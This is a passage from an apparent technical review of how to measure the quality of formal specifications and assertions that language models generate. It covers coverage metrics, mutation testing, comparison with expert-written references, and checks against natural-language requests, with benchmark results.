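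AgileAssert ranks a circuit's signals by importance and prompts a language model to write assertions about the top ones. On a large cryptographic circuit called Pairing, a single assertion reached 99.51% cone coverage by the paper's adjusted measure but detected 0.47% of the injected errors. On a small processor, picorv32, one assertion reached 50.43% coverage and detected none of the errors.

### Proof coverage for programs

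Dafny applies proof coverage to software by listing the statements that a proof did not use. ProofPulse also treats full coverage as a sign that the specification is strong.

A contract can have complete coverage and still be weak. One contract for the method `Larger` requires only that the result be at least as large as both inputs. The proof needs the condition and both assignments, so coverage is complete, but the contract would allow the method to return 100 for inputs 3 and 5. Contracts like this one may explain many of the weak specifications that ProofPulse classified as strong.

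The opposite error can occur when a line only makes a program faster, because the proof of a contract that fully specifies the answer may not use that line. An unused line is therefore a good place to look for a gap in the contract, but it is not evidence of one until somebody has checked what the line is for.

### Coverage compared with seeded bugs

AssertLLM2 is the most thorough comparison of these measures so far. Wu and colleagues assembled 83 open-source designs in 13 categories, from serial interfaces to processors, averaging 2,888 lines of code. They used a model to reorganise each design's original document into a standard structure, and experts checked the result clause by clause. Each design also has a trusted version of the code, which the models are never given.

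The team created each mutant by making a single change to the trusted code, such as shifting an index, deleting a branch, forcing a condition to be true or swapping two connections. They focused on signals that the document describes, since a model could reasonably be expected to constrain those. An equivalence checker removed mutants that behaved the same as the trusted code, leaving twenty per design.

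Six models wrote assertions from the documents alone, three times for each design. An assertion counted towards coverage and bug detection only if JasperGold could prove that it held for the trusted code. A mutant counted as caught if at least one of these proven assertions failed on it. The table gives averages over single runs, except in the last column, which pools the assertions from all three runs.

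| Model | Assertions proved | Cone coverage | Proof coverage | Formal coverage | Mutants caught | Caught by three runs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 65.65% | 23.30% | 22.38% | 11.69% | 16.31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 61.69% | 22.46% | 21.18% | 10.19% | 14.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62.47% | 20.19% | 19.16% | 9.76% | 18.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 22 | 58.70% | 16.75% | 15.73% | 9.20% | 15.32% |
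| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 of 18 | 54.88% | 12.77% | 12.07% | 6.82% | 12.18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 13 | 37.27% | 9.09% | 8.46% | 5.08% | 8.04% |

Two thirds of the logic could in principle affect the best model's assertions, but the assertions depended on less than a quarter of it and caught about one mutant in nine. The paper's text puts the highest catch rate for pooled runs in the "high-20% range", but the highest rate in its table is 18.51%.

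In single runs, the six models rank in the same order by proof coverage as by the share of mutants caught. The order by cone coverage is the same except that two models are swapped. A large difference in coverage between two models is therefore informative. When the runs are pooled, however, the rankings of the leading models no longer match. Gemini catches the most mutants, but Claude and GPT-5.2 have higher proof coverage.

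Pooling also shows how insensitive cone coverage is. Adding two more runs nearly doubled the share of mutants that Gemini's assertions caught, from 9.76% to 18.51%, but raised cone coverage only from 62.47% to 66.89%. Most of the new assertions constrained logic already in the cone.

The measures diverge further on individual designs. For the encryption circuit PRESENT, cone and proof coverage were both close to their maximum, but the assertions caught only a moderate share of the mutants. For the coprocessor xgate, the assertions caught a fair number of mutants despite low proof coverage. The quality of the document also affected coverage. On a unit that computes trigonometric functions, using the original document instead of the reorganised one reduced cone coverage from 75.57% to 37.17% and proof coverage from 11.17% to 5.80%.

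The benchmark's other task gives the model the document and code containing five bugs, then counts how many bugs the model's assertions expose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this task on 12 designs. On PRESENT and a signal-processing circuit, seeing the faulty code helped more than seeing the correct code, presumably because the mismatch with the document pointed to the fault. On the larger openMSP430 and xgate, seeing the faulty code hurt, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the model followed the code instead of the document.

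All six models have newer successors, so the absolute numbers are probably too low for current systems. The mutants are also small, local changes, unlike the errors that would come from misunderstanding the whole document.

### One controller, three sets of assertions

*AssertGen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case on an I2C controller, which manages a two-wire connection between chips. The system derives verification goals from the document, traces the relevant signals through the layers of the code, and then writes assertions. The paper compares it with two earlier systems, AssertLLM and Spec2Assertion.

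| System | Cone coverage | Proof coverage | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertGen | 98.80% | 98.35% | 31.14% |
| AssertLLM | 86.71% | 4.43% | under 2% |
| Spec2Assertion | 98.41% | 0.26% | under 2% |

AssertGen and Spec2Assertion have the same cone coverage, but AssertGen has much higher proof coverage and detects more mutants. AssertGen's proofs used nearly all the logic, but its assertions still missed more than two thirds of the mutants.

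AssertGen also had an advantage because it reads the circuit's code, while the two baselines are designed to work from the document. On SHA3, a circuit that computes cryptographic hashes, its lead was small, with 15.35% of mutants detected against 11.36% for AssertLLM. Lyu and colleagues argue that a high detection rate is not always necessary, because engineers write assertions for selected important properties. That is fair for a hand-picked set, but it makes the detection rate a poor argument for replacing other checks.

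### Feeding the gaps back to the model

Some systems also use a coverage report as a to-do list, and they differ in what they count as a gap.

*CoverAssert* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) looks for requirements in the design document that no assertion covers. A model splits the document into sections and individual requirements, and the system matches each assertion to a requirement by the assertion's meaning and the signals it mentions. The system sends requirements without an assertion back to the generator until every section is at least 85% covered. With AssertLLM as the generator, two rounds on the I2C controller raised the number of proved assertions from 58 to 85. Toggle coverage, which reflects whether signals switch between 0 and 1, rose from 62% to 80.52%.

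These gains have two caveats. The team computed coverage within the assertions' cones of influence, so the denominator may have changed between rounds. They also did not test the assertions on mutants, so a requirement could be counted as covered by an assertion that mentions the right signals but constrains almost nothing.

Listing the mutants (deliberately altered versions of the circuit) that a set of assertions fails to catch is a more demanding way to find its gaps. *Coverage-Driven RTL Assertion Generation with Formal Exploration and Neuro-Symbolic Refinement* (Yan, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presents NeuroAssertion, which first uses a model checker to find runs that reach rarely used branches. Random testing can easily miss these, since a branch that needs one particular value of an 8-bit signal comes up only about once in 256 random tests. A search program derives initial assertions from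 the model checker's runs, and the system checks which mutants they miss. GPT-5 then proposes an assertion for each missed mutant. If the proposed assertion is false for the circuit, GPT-5 writes a small grammar built around the same signals, and the search program looks for a true assertion within it.

On the I2C controller, the full system detected 36.21% of the mutants. Removing the feedback stage lowered this to about 17%, and also removing the model checker's runs lowered it to about 10%. GPT-5 alone with a planning prompt detected 7.83%. The feedback helps, but mutation coverage is used both to guide the system and to evaluate it, so some of the gain may be specific to those mutants, as with SpecRL's tests.

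AssertCoder also sends undetected mutants back to the model, and Tian and colleagues report much higher detection rates: 84.3% of mutants on an I2C controller, 87.2% on an encryption circuit and 85.4% on openMSP430. The figures for the I2C controller are inconsistent. The paper reports 92 assertions that detect an average of 0.63 mutants each, which allows at most 58 detected mutants. But it also reports using 100 to 300 mutants for each design, and 84.3% of that is at least 84. At least one of these figures must measure something other than what the paper defines.

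*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) uses surviving mutants to decide when to stop prompting the model. Each round tests the assertions against 20 mutants, and if they catch fewer than 85% of the valid ones, the survivors go back to the model. For six of the seven designs, the final assertions caught between 90% and 100% of valid mutants, and two of those designs reached 100% in the first round.

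The exception was a memory controller, whose score stayed at 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this to mutants that change timing settings but have no visible effect within the number of cycles the proof explores. Other surviving mutants changed disabled code or delay annotations that the verifier ignores. A low score can therefore result from the mutants or the proof's cycle limit instead of the assertions.

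### Why scores from different studies don't compare

Four of these studies tested assertions on mutants of an I2C controller, apparently versions of the same open-source design:

| Study | Share of mutants detected |
|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | AssertGen 31.14%, AssertLLM under 2% |
| Tian and colleagues | AssertCoder 84.3%, AssertLLM 79.8%, GPT-4o alone 41.0% |
| Yan and colleagues | NeuroAssertion 36.21%, GPT-5 alone 7.83% |
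| Wang and colleagues | AgileAssert 13.49%, with 28 assertions |

AssertLLM detected under 2% of the mutants in one study and 79.8% in another. GPT-4o with a simple prompt appears to beat NeuroAssertion, even though NeuroAssertion uses a newer model and can learn from the mutants. Differences between the systems can't fully explain either result, because the studies used different tools and rules to create mutants. Tian and colleagues based theirs on real bugs, which may change larger parts of the behaviour. Detection rates for SHA3 vary just as widely, from 15.35% for AssertGen to 100% for Krishnamurthy's system. Rankings within one study are somewhat informative, but percentages mean very little without a description of the mutants.

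### What coverage cannot see

Coverage is measured as a share of the logic in the circuit, so it doesn't count logic that is missing. Suppose the document also requires the arbiter to stop granting access when an error signal arrives, but the designer forgot to build this. Cone and proof coverage can both still reach 100%. Mutants don't expose the omission either, because they only alter existing code.

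Comparing assertions with the document does reveal this omission, because the requirement about errors has no assertion. When the model writes one, the proof fails. AgileAssert keeps only assertions that JasperGold has proved about the design, so it would discard the one that exposed the bug. Tian and colleagues instead examine failed assertions by hand to decide whether the assertion or the circuit is wrong.

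If the document doesn't mention errors either, every measure in this section can give a perfect score. The missing behaviour is in neither the code nor the list of requirements, so only somebody who knows what the arbiter is for could notice it.

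## Comparing with specifications written by experts

An expert who knows what a piece of code is for can write a requirement that is missing from the code. Many benchmarks therefore include expert-written contracts as references, and researchers grade a model by comparing its contract with the reference. They can compare the wording, ask another model whether the two contracts agree, or have a verifier try to prove that each contract implies the other.

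### Similar wording and similar meaning

Text-similarity scores measure how many words or symbols two contracts share. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which come from research on translation and summarisation, treat all symbols alike. VerusEval, Wang and colleagues' framework for grading Verus contracts, adds a score for features specific to specifications, such as quantifiers, types of clause and function names. Other scores represent each contract as a tree of operators and count the edits needed to turn one tree into the other.

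*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how such scores can mislead. The task is to find the integer square root of N, which is 3 for N = 10. The model's contract and the reference both require the result r to satisfy r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The model's contract obtains r by calling the program inside the contract, while the reference names the result directly. Although a prover showed that the two are equivalent, they scored only 0.444 out of 1 for shared symbols and 0.435 for tree similarity.

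The other task is to compute the area of a triangle from its base and height. The model's contract correctly requires half their product. The reference, which comes from the CLEVER benchmark, lacks a pair of brackets and so requires nothing unless the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999. This pair scored 0.688 for shared symbols, higher than the pair whose two specifications have the same meaning.

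A language model can compare specifications that are worded differently, but its judgement depends on what it is given to compare. VerusEval has a model score each contract from 0 to 1 and list any missing, excessive or empty clauses. Contracts that Verus had accepted averaged 0.93 when the judge compared them with the program and 0.78 when it compared them with the reference. The score against the program is less informative, because the verifier has already proved that the contract is true of the program, and the program doesn't show which guarantees an expert would have included. Verus could prove only 46.8% of these contracts equivalent to their references. Wang and colleagues use the judge's explanations to locate possible problems but never count a contract as faulty because of its score.

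### Comparing by proof

One of VerusEval's tasks is to return a shortest list from a non-empty collection of lists. For the collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the right answer is [3]. A model's contract required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to be in the collection, so the contract would also allow [9]. Verus accepted this contract because the program does return a list of the minimum length.

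Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of the generated contract, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. VerusEval asks Verus to prove four implications:

| Implication | What it says about the generated contract | Shortest-list contract |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⟹ P | It admits every input that the reference admits | holds |
| Q ⟹ Q₀ | It permits only outputs that the reference permits | fails, because of [9] |
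| P ⟹ P₀ | It admits only inputs that the reference admits | holds |
| Q₀ ⟹ Q | It permits every output that the reference permits | holds |

If P₀ ⟹ P and Q ⟹ Q₀, the generated contract rejects everything the reference rejects, so it is complete relative to the reference. If P ⟹ P₀ and Q₀ ⟹ Q, it accepts everything the reference accepts, so it is sound relative to the reference. If all four implications hold, the contracts are equivalent. The shortest-list contract is therefore sound but incomplete. Wang and colleagues swap the two terms, so in their usage it is "complete but unsound".

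Preconditions need their own comparison because a contract can have a perfect postcondition and still be unusable. Nair and colleagues constructed a contract for returning any integer greater than x, with the right postcondition and the precondition `false`. It passed every test of its postcondition, but it admits no input, so the implication P₀ ⟹ P fails.

Yang and colleagues point out that a failed proof may reflect the limits of the prover rather than an error in the specification. *Path2Spec* (2026) uses the Z3 solver to compare contracts in a similar way, and puts those it cannot compare with the reference in a separate category.

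Proofs can also fail because VerusEval compares the postconditions on all inputs, including those that the preconditions exclude. Suppose two contracts both require x ≥ 0, but one defines the result as x and the other as the absolute value of x. They agree on every permitted input, but neither postcondition implies the other, because they differ when x is negative. Wang and colleagues accept this imprecision because the method lets them attribute a failure to either the precondition or the postcondition.

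The results also depend heavily on the prover. Nair and colleagues used an automatic proof search on Lean specifications written by GPT-5.6, and it established equivalence for at most 2.1% of them in any configuration. For a task to sort a list and remove duplicates, the reference specification required a sorted rearrangement of the list without its duplicates, while the model's specification required a strictly increasing list with the same members as the input. The two are equivalent, but the search found no proof.

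Much higher rates are possible. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a Lean dataset of 3,037 problems, each with two postconditions, one easy to read and one that a computer can run. They proved the two equivalent for every problem, after correcting 31 in which the attempted proofs exposed an error. These pairs were easier to match than two independently written contracts, because the same pipeline had produced both postconditions. Even so, a rate of 2% probably results more from the limits of the proof search than from the specifications.

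### What VerusEval found

Wang and colleagues tested four systems that generate contracts and proofs for Verus, using five models, with and without solved examples in the prompt. They ran 18 combinations of system, model and prompt on 762 tasks from five existing collections, which produced 13,716 files. Verus accepted 7,134 of them. Of these, 53 lacked the requested function, which left 7,081 usable contracts.

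Each contract then went through three checks. The first looked for vacuous contracts, the second ran tests with correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, and the third tried to prove the four implications.

| Check | Contracts flagged, of 7,081 |
|---|---|
| Trivial precondition or postcondition | 104 |
| Input-output tests | 1,672 |
| Comparison with the reference | 3,765 |
| At least one of these | 3,790 |

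Only 2,995 contracts (42.3%) passed all three checks. Another 296 had no flag but at least one unfinished check.

Some of the other 57.7%, the flagged contracts, may still be correct. For 2,083 of them, the only evidence of a fault is a failed proof. The team had a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality for 44.7% of the flagged contracts, which is about a quarter of all accepted contracts. The true share of faulty contracts could be well above that, but the study can't establish how far above.

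Passing the tests was also weak evidence of agreement with the reference. Of the 4,749 contracts that passed every available test, Verus proved that 78.7% were complete relative to the reference, 71.0% were sound relative to it, and 63.2% were both, and therefore equivalent to it. The share proved equivalent was between 51.0% and 70.5% for every combination of system, model and prompt.

The study also confirms that a system can look better by writing looser contracts. With GPT-4o and solved examples, Verus accepted 77.0% of the files from the system AutoVerus and 73.4% of those from StarVerus. But AutoVerus scored 87.4% on the check for postconditions that are always true, compared with 99.6% for StarVerus. DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, with no clear difference in how often their contracts matched the references. Most of these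 models are now old, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current systems.

### Which differences the tests missed

Wang and colleagues altered contracts to find out what the tests can detect. They started from 395 generated contracts that Verus had proved equivalent to their references and that passed all their tests. Each alteration changed either the precondition or the postcondition, by adding or deleting a clause or by tightening or loosening a comparison, such as replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0. The team kept the 943 altered contracts that Verus still accepted with the original program and confirmed to be stronger or weaker as intended.

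| Alteration | Contracts | Detected by the tests | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | 394 | 391 | a valid input that the contract now excludes |
| Weaker precondition | 62 | 46 | an invalid input that it now admits |
| Weaker postcondition | 415 | 334 | a wrong output that it now accepts |
| Stronger postcondition | 72 | 0 | a right output that it now rejects |
| **Total** | **943** | **771 (81.8%)** | |

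The tests missed all 72 strengthened postconditions because of how the team made the tests and chose the alterations. Verus had accepted each altered contract, so the verified program satisfies the stronger postcondition. The right outputs in the tests come from running the reference program, so they also satisfy the stronger postcondition as long as the two programs return the same results. The wrong outputs don't reveal the change either, because a stronger postcondition rejects everything that the original rejected.

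The tests contain only the answer that the program returns, so they cannot reveal the change. Only a second correct answer could do that, such as [5, 4] instead of [4, 5] in Lahiri's task about shared elements.

Most of the other misses occurred because no test distinguished the old contract from the new one. In one task, the precondition required N to be positive and the array to have length N. Deleting the first requirement allowed N = 0, but every invalid input in the tests also had an array of the wrong length, so the contract still rejected them all. Wang and colleagues recommend testing with invalid inputs that each violate a different requirement, and wrong outputs that each violate a different guarantee.

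The overall rate of 81.8% depends on how common each type of alteration was. Strengthened postconditions were rare because most of them were false for the unchanged program and Verus rejected them. If the four types had been equally common and the detection rate for each had stayed the same, the tests would have caught about 63% of the alterations.

### When the reference is at fault

A generated contract can fail the comparison because it appears stronger than the reference. Of the 3,765 generated contracts that the comparison flagged, Verus proved 1,599 at least as strong as the reference but could not prove the converse.

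The reference may be too weak. VerusEval's task `min_array` is to find the smallest element of an array, but its reference did not require the result to be in the array, so it would have accepted 0 as the minimum of [3, 5]. According to a comment in the file, the guarantee was lost in translation from Dafny. Eleven accepted contracts from five models included the guarantee, and all failed the comparison because of it. The team added the guarantee to the reference, along with the invariants needed to prove it, and Verus accepted the result with the program unchanged. Ten of the contracts were then provably equivalent to the reference. The other still failed because the comparison of postconditions does not assume that the array is non-empty.

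The generated contract may instead require too much. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives a contract for binary search that allows any position where the value occurs. A search for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6] may return position 1 or 2. If a program always returns the first match, a model may write that into the contract. The program would pass verification, but the contract would reject other correct programs, including the one in the paper, which returns position 2.

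The contracts may also be equivalent although the proof failed, as with the two ways of describing a sorted list without duplicates.

If several models independently include a guarantee that the reference lacks, as in `min_array`, that is a good reason to inspect the reference, though models can also share a misreading. Wang and colleagues used such patterns, along with checks for trivial contracts, to select 61 of the 762 references for review. Two judges assessed each one and agreed on 57, and an expert then settled all the labels. Of the 36 references with candidate defects, 20 left part of the behaviour unconstrained, seven stated a condition incorrectly, six were vacuous, and three concerned a property that a Verus contract cannot express.

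The reviewers found candidate defects in 36 of the 61 references they checked, so at least 4.7% of the 762 references have one. The proportion among the 61 can't be used to estimate how common defects are overall, because the team selected references that already looked suspicious. The reviewers also compared each reference with its program, not with the original task, so some of the 36 may be loose on purpose.

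The CLEVER audit by Sosso and colleagues gives a clearer picture of why comparisons fail, because it used much stronger provers. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification for each of the 161 tasks and had an hour to prove it equivalent to the reference. In its first run it succeeded on 59, whereas the best result in the original CLEVER paper was three. The agent gave these reasons for the other 102:

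| Reason for the failed comparison | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference was wrong | 66 |
| Both specifications were valid readings of the description | 22 |
| The generated specification was wrong | 9 |
| Both were wrong | 1 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

According to the agent's own diagnoses from one run, 48 of the 80 references that the full audit judged faulty express the requirement incorrectly in Lean. Fifteen references used "and" where they needed "if … then", and twelve lacked brackets, including the one for the triangle's area. Others misstated the task. For example, the reference for a simple cipher shifts letters the wrong way, so it describes decryption instead of encryption.

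When both specifications were valid, the model's was usually stronger. One task is to find a root of a polynomial, and the agents' specifications all required an exact root. The reference specification allows an approximate root, although the task description doesn't mention approximation. The required return type can hold only rational numbers, and some of the polynomials have no rational root, so no program could meet the agents' specifications on every input.

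Writing a verified program for each reference would not have revealed many of the defects. The same agent proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 flawed entries, a count that includes one with a faulty helper definition. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 entries whose flaw made the specification weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64. As with generated contracts, a proof is least likely to expose a reference that is too weak.

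Even a successful comparison can be misleading. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other. Two specifications that no program can meet are therefore equivalent, whatever they require. For example, a specification that requires a result to be both 0 and 1 would count as equivalent to one that requires it to be both 2 and 3. Sosso and colleagues found two proofs of this kind. In VerusEval, 17 trivial contracts were provably equivalent to their references because the references were trivial in the same way.

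Two specifications can also agree because they contain the same mistake. When experts reviewed 300 of the AuXSpec problems, they found errors in 21, and in nine cases both postconditions expressed the same misunderstanding of the task. Random testing and DafnyCert had also exposed gaps in specifications that other benchmarks treated as reliable. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building verified software, lets an agent submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible to meet or contradicts another one. The agent then doesn't lose marks for the benchmark's mistake, but it can't use this method to report a reference specification that is merely too weak.

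### When models match people

Researchers can also compare models with people by how many faults their specifications detect, which doesn't require the specifications to be equivalent. *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* (Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, Automated Software Engineering conference, 2025) reported that assertions written by a model had an average mutation score of 43%, compared with 45% for those written by developers.

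These assertions are test oracles, which each check the result of one test. The team collected 13,866 of them from 135 Java projects, all added after the models' training data ended. They removed each assertion, had ten open models write a replacement, and compared the text. In the best configuration, about 31% of the replacements contained the original assertion or were contained in it. As with contracts, that figure excludes assertions that check the same thing in different words.

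The mutation scores come from a much smaller experiment with one model, Qwen2.5 32B, and four projects. The model wrote 79 assertions, of which 32 did not compile and 8 failed on the existing code. The team judged all 8 incorrect and measured the mutation score with the remaining 39.

| Project | No assertions | Model's assertions | Developers' assertions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
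| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% | 80% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% | 52% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 45% | 50% |

The model did worse than the developers on three of the four projects, and on those three, adding its assertions to the developers' did not raise the score. The near-tie in the averages depends on nfe, which supplied 27 of the 39 assertions. Without it, the averages would be 31% for the model and 40% for the developers.

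The experiment shows that a fairly small model can write useful assertions. Tests with the model's assertions scored on average more than twice as high as tests with none, and on nfe the assertions caught many faults that the developers' assertions had missed. But the score leaves out the half of the model's assertions that somebody would have had to fix or discard. The developers' assertions were also a modest standard, since they missed more than half of the mutants. And an assertion about one test only has to be right for one input, whereas a contract has to be right for every input it permits, so a model that matches developers at writing assertions may still write contracts with serious gaps.

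## Checking a specification against the request in plain language

When someone asks for a new program, the request is often the only thing to check a specification against, because no trusted code or expert's specification exists. A prover can't compare a formal specification with a request in English. One can instead translate the specification back into English, formalise the request a second time, or turn the request into concrete examples that the specification should accept or reject.

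### Translating the specification back into English

The simplest check is to give a model both the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that reading the request biases the model toward finding a match. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two model calls. The first receives only the specification and describes it in English. The second receives the request and that description, but not the specification, and judges whether the two guarantee the same thing.

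In one of their examples, the request is to remove the front element of an array and return the rest. With different variable names, the contract is:

```dafny
method remove_front(xs: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures xs[0..xs.Length - 1] == rest[..]
```

A Dafny slice `xs[i..j]` starts at position i and stops before position j. For [7, 8, 9], this contract requires [7, 8], but the user wanted [8, 9], so the slice should have been `xs[1..]`. The contract permits only one output for each input, so the two-call proof that DafnyCert uses would not reveal the mistake. The first model wrote that the result contains all elements except the last, even though the method's name suggests the opposite. The second model then only had to distinguish removing the first element from removing the last.

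In October 2026 the team tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. In 362 of the pairs, the formal statement is a Dafny contract. The rest use theorem statements from competition mathematics, written in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, another proof assistant.

Benchmarks like this usually get their mismatched pairs by damaging correct ones. A judge could then score well by noticing which statements look edited. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 control items, which they rewrote without changing the meaning. For a method that swaps two numbers, one control merges `ensures x == Y` and `ensures y == X` into `ensures (x == Y) && (y == X)`. The correct verdict on every control is a match, so a judge that rejects all edited statements gets every control wrong. The team used Dafny and Lean to prove that each rewrite in those languages was equivalent to the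 original. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used only rewriting rules that hold for any statement, such as replacing P with "not not P".

Each score below is the average of the percentage of matching pairs that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs that it rejected.

| | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
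| One call with guidance | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The guidance lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch, and claimcheck's judge receives it too. The second row is therefore the fair comparison, and claimcheck beats it by 4.2 to 6.0 points. Its lead over the first row is 8.2 to 9.8 points. Another experiment supports the team's explanation of the gain. When the first model could also see the request, claimcheck rejected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the mismatched pairs.

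Most of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. On Dafny, claimcheck also caught slightly more mismatches than the guided single call (94.5% against 92.3%), but on Lean it caught fewer (88.4% against 95.9%). Someone who worries more about missed errors than about false alarms might prefer the single call for Lean.

The gain also depends on the judge. The team compared judges using a variant of claimcheck in which the judge sees both the specification and the description. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 18.6 to 25.2 points higher with this variant than with a single unguided call. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored within a point of its guided single call in every language. It already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with one unguided call, so apparently it could read the formal statements accurately alongside the request, and a smaller model's description added little.

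Back-translation may still help strong models despite this result. With Sonnet as the judge, hiding the specification improved results by 1.4 to 4.5 points, and the team did not report that version for Gemini. The benchmark may also be too easy to show a difference, since 92% of the mismatched statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq are the original with a "not" in front. However, Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which back-translation did clearly worse than a single call on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by people.

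A more structured comparison may catch more errors. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check that matches the request and the description clause by clause in both directions. If a clause of the request is missing from the description, the specification probably requires too little, and if the description has an extra clause, the specification may require too much. *Fyan* (2026) compares a structured audit with a one-shot judge on mathematical statements. The audit missed 19 mismatches and raised 39 false alarms, while the judge missed 27 and raised 8. With a second set of labels, the audit missed 46 mismatches and raised 10 false alarms, while the judge missed 75 and raised none. In a repair loop, catching more mismatches is often worth the extra false alarms.

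### Formalising the request twice

Another check is to formalise the request twice and accept the result only if a prover can show that the two versions are equivalent.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a round trip to check specifications. A model formalises a rule, translates the result back into English, and formalises that translation. They then check whether the two formalisations are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, between 45% and 67% passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three repairs, 79% to 86% passed.

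The second formalisation depends on the first because it is written from a description of it. Suppose a rule forbids passing a school bus unless the driver is going the other way on a divided road, and the first formalisation drops the exception. The description and the second formalisation will then lack it too, so the two formalisations will agree. A separate language model compared the rules with their descriptions and classified the meanings as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed. Amrollahi and colleagues caution that these classifications are noisy.

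Formalising the original text both times avoids the problem, but the versions then agree much less often. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* had GPT-4.1 mini formalise the numerical eligibility criteria of clinical trials twice, and the two versions agreed for 59.3% of the documents. A stronger pair of models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed for only 34.4%. The prompts caused some of this disagreement, because one called for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent. In an earlier version of the experiment, both formalisations started from the same list of facts extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 documents passed immediately. Agreement was almost automatic because the model had no chance to read the text in two ways.

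*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes a tool in which two models formalise each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work. On four hardware designs, all 45 disagreements between the models involved a real error. When the models agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. Disagreement is therefore a reliable warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a specification is right. Agreement is also rare. Even when the tool ignored differences that other requirements already rule out, it accepted only 31 of 104 readings, leaving people to review the rest.

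### Why voting fails when errors are shared

One could choose among many drafts by grouping those that mean the same thing and taking one from the largest group. Dai and colleagues show how this fails on HumanEval/135, where the task is to return the last position in an array where the element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none.

The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications, of which five were correct. Eight others accept the right position but also wrongly accept −1 for every array. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], they accept −1 as well as the right answer, which is 1 because 0 is smaller than 6. Since these eight outnumber the five correct specifications, the vote chooses an incomplete one.

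Drafts from one model tend to repeat the same mistake, so matching faulty drafts can outnumber the correct ones. More samples would then only make the faulty group's lead more certain. If every faulty draft had a different mistake, five matching correct drafts would be enough to form the largest group.

### Contrapuntal languages

To separate the errors, Dai and colleagues have the model write the specification in two languages built for that one task. The procedure has four steps:

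1. The model writes ten drafts in ordinary logic.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and uses the fragments as the vocabulary of two new languages. Both languages can express every draft, but each draft must have a different structure in each language.
3. The model formalises the request ten times in each language.
4. A solver compares the results, and the system keeps only specifications that are provably equivalent to one written in the other language.

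For a draft of the form "p implies q", the first language might have the building blocks "p implies …" and "q", while the second has "… implies …", "p" and "q", so the draft takes two blocks in the first language and three in the second. The model can't reuse the structure of a faulty draft in both languages, so it should be less likely to make the same mistake twice. The method still uses faulty drafts because their fragments may be correct. On HumanEval/135, both languages contained fragments that allow −1 only when no suitable position exists, and the system accepted the correct specification.

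The team tested the method on HumanEval+ and on harder problems from LiveCodeBench, with three model settings. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted the reference outputs and rejected at least one wrong output from every faulty program. The shares of correct specifications below are averages over the three settings.

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct |
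|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 73.3% | 52.4% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Round trip | 64.6% | 49.3% | 52.0% | 28.2% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 29.8% | 60.3% | 8.8% | 56.6% |

The gains of 12.0% and 42.9% in the paper's abstract are relative to the best alternative in each setting. The method is more accurate, but it accepts a specification for far fewer tasks, and about four in ten of the specifications it accepts are still wrong. Accepting fewer is partly justified, because the model's initial drafts included a correct specification for only 39.2% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13.0% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting and the round trip must therefore often have accepted wrong ones. But the comparison doesn't include a vote that abstains when its lead is small, which would probably also be more accurate than an ordinary vote.

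There is more direct evidence that specifications in different languages are less likely to share an error, though the effect is modest. Dai and colleagues took pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often both were wrong in the same way. On HumanEval+, this happened in 25.2% of pairs when both specifications were in ordinary logic and 21.9% when each was in a different language. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%. The pairing rule also seems to matter. When the team built the specifications in each language from a separate half of the drafts, without requiring different structures, the share of correct specifications fell by 15% in relative terms.

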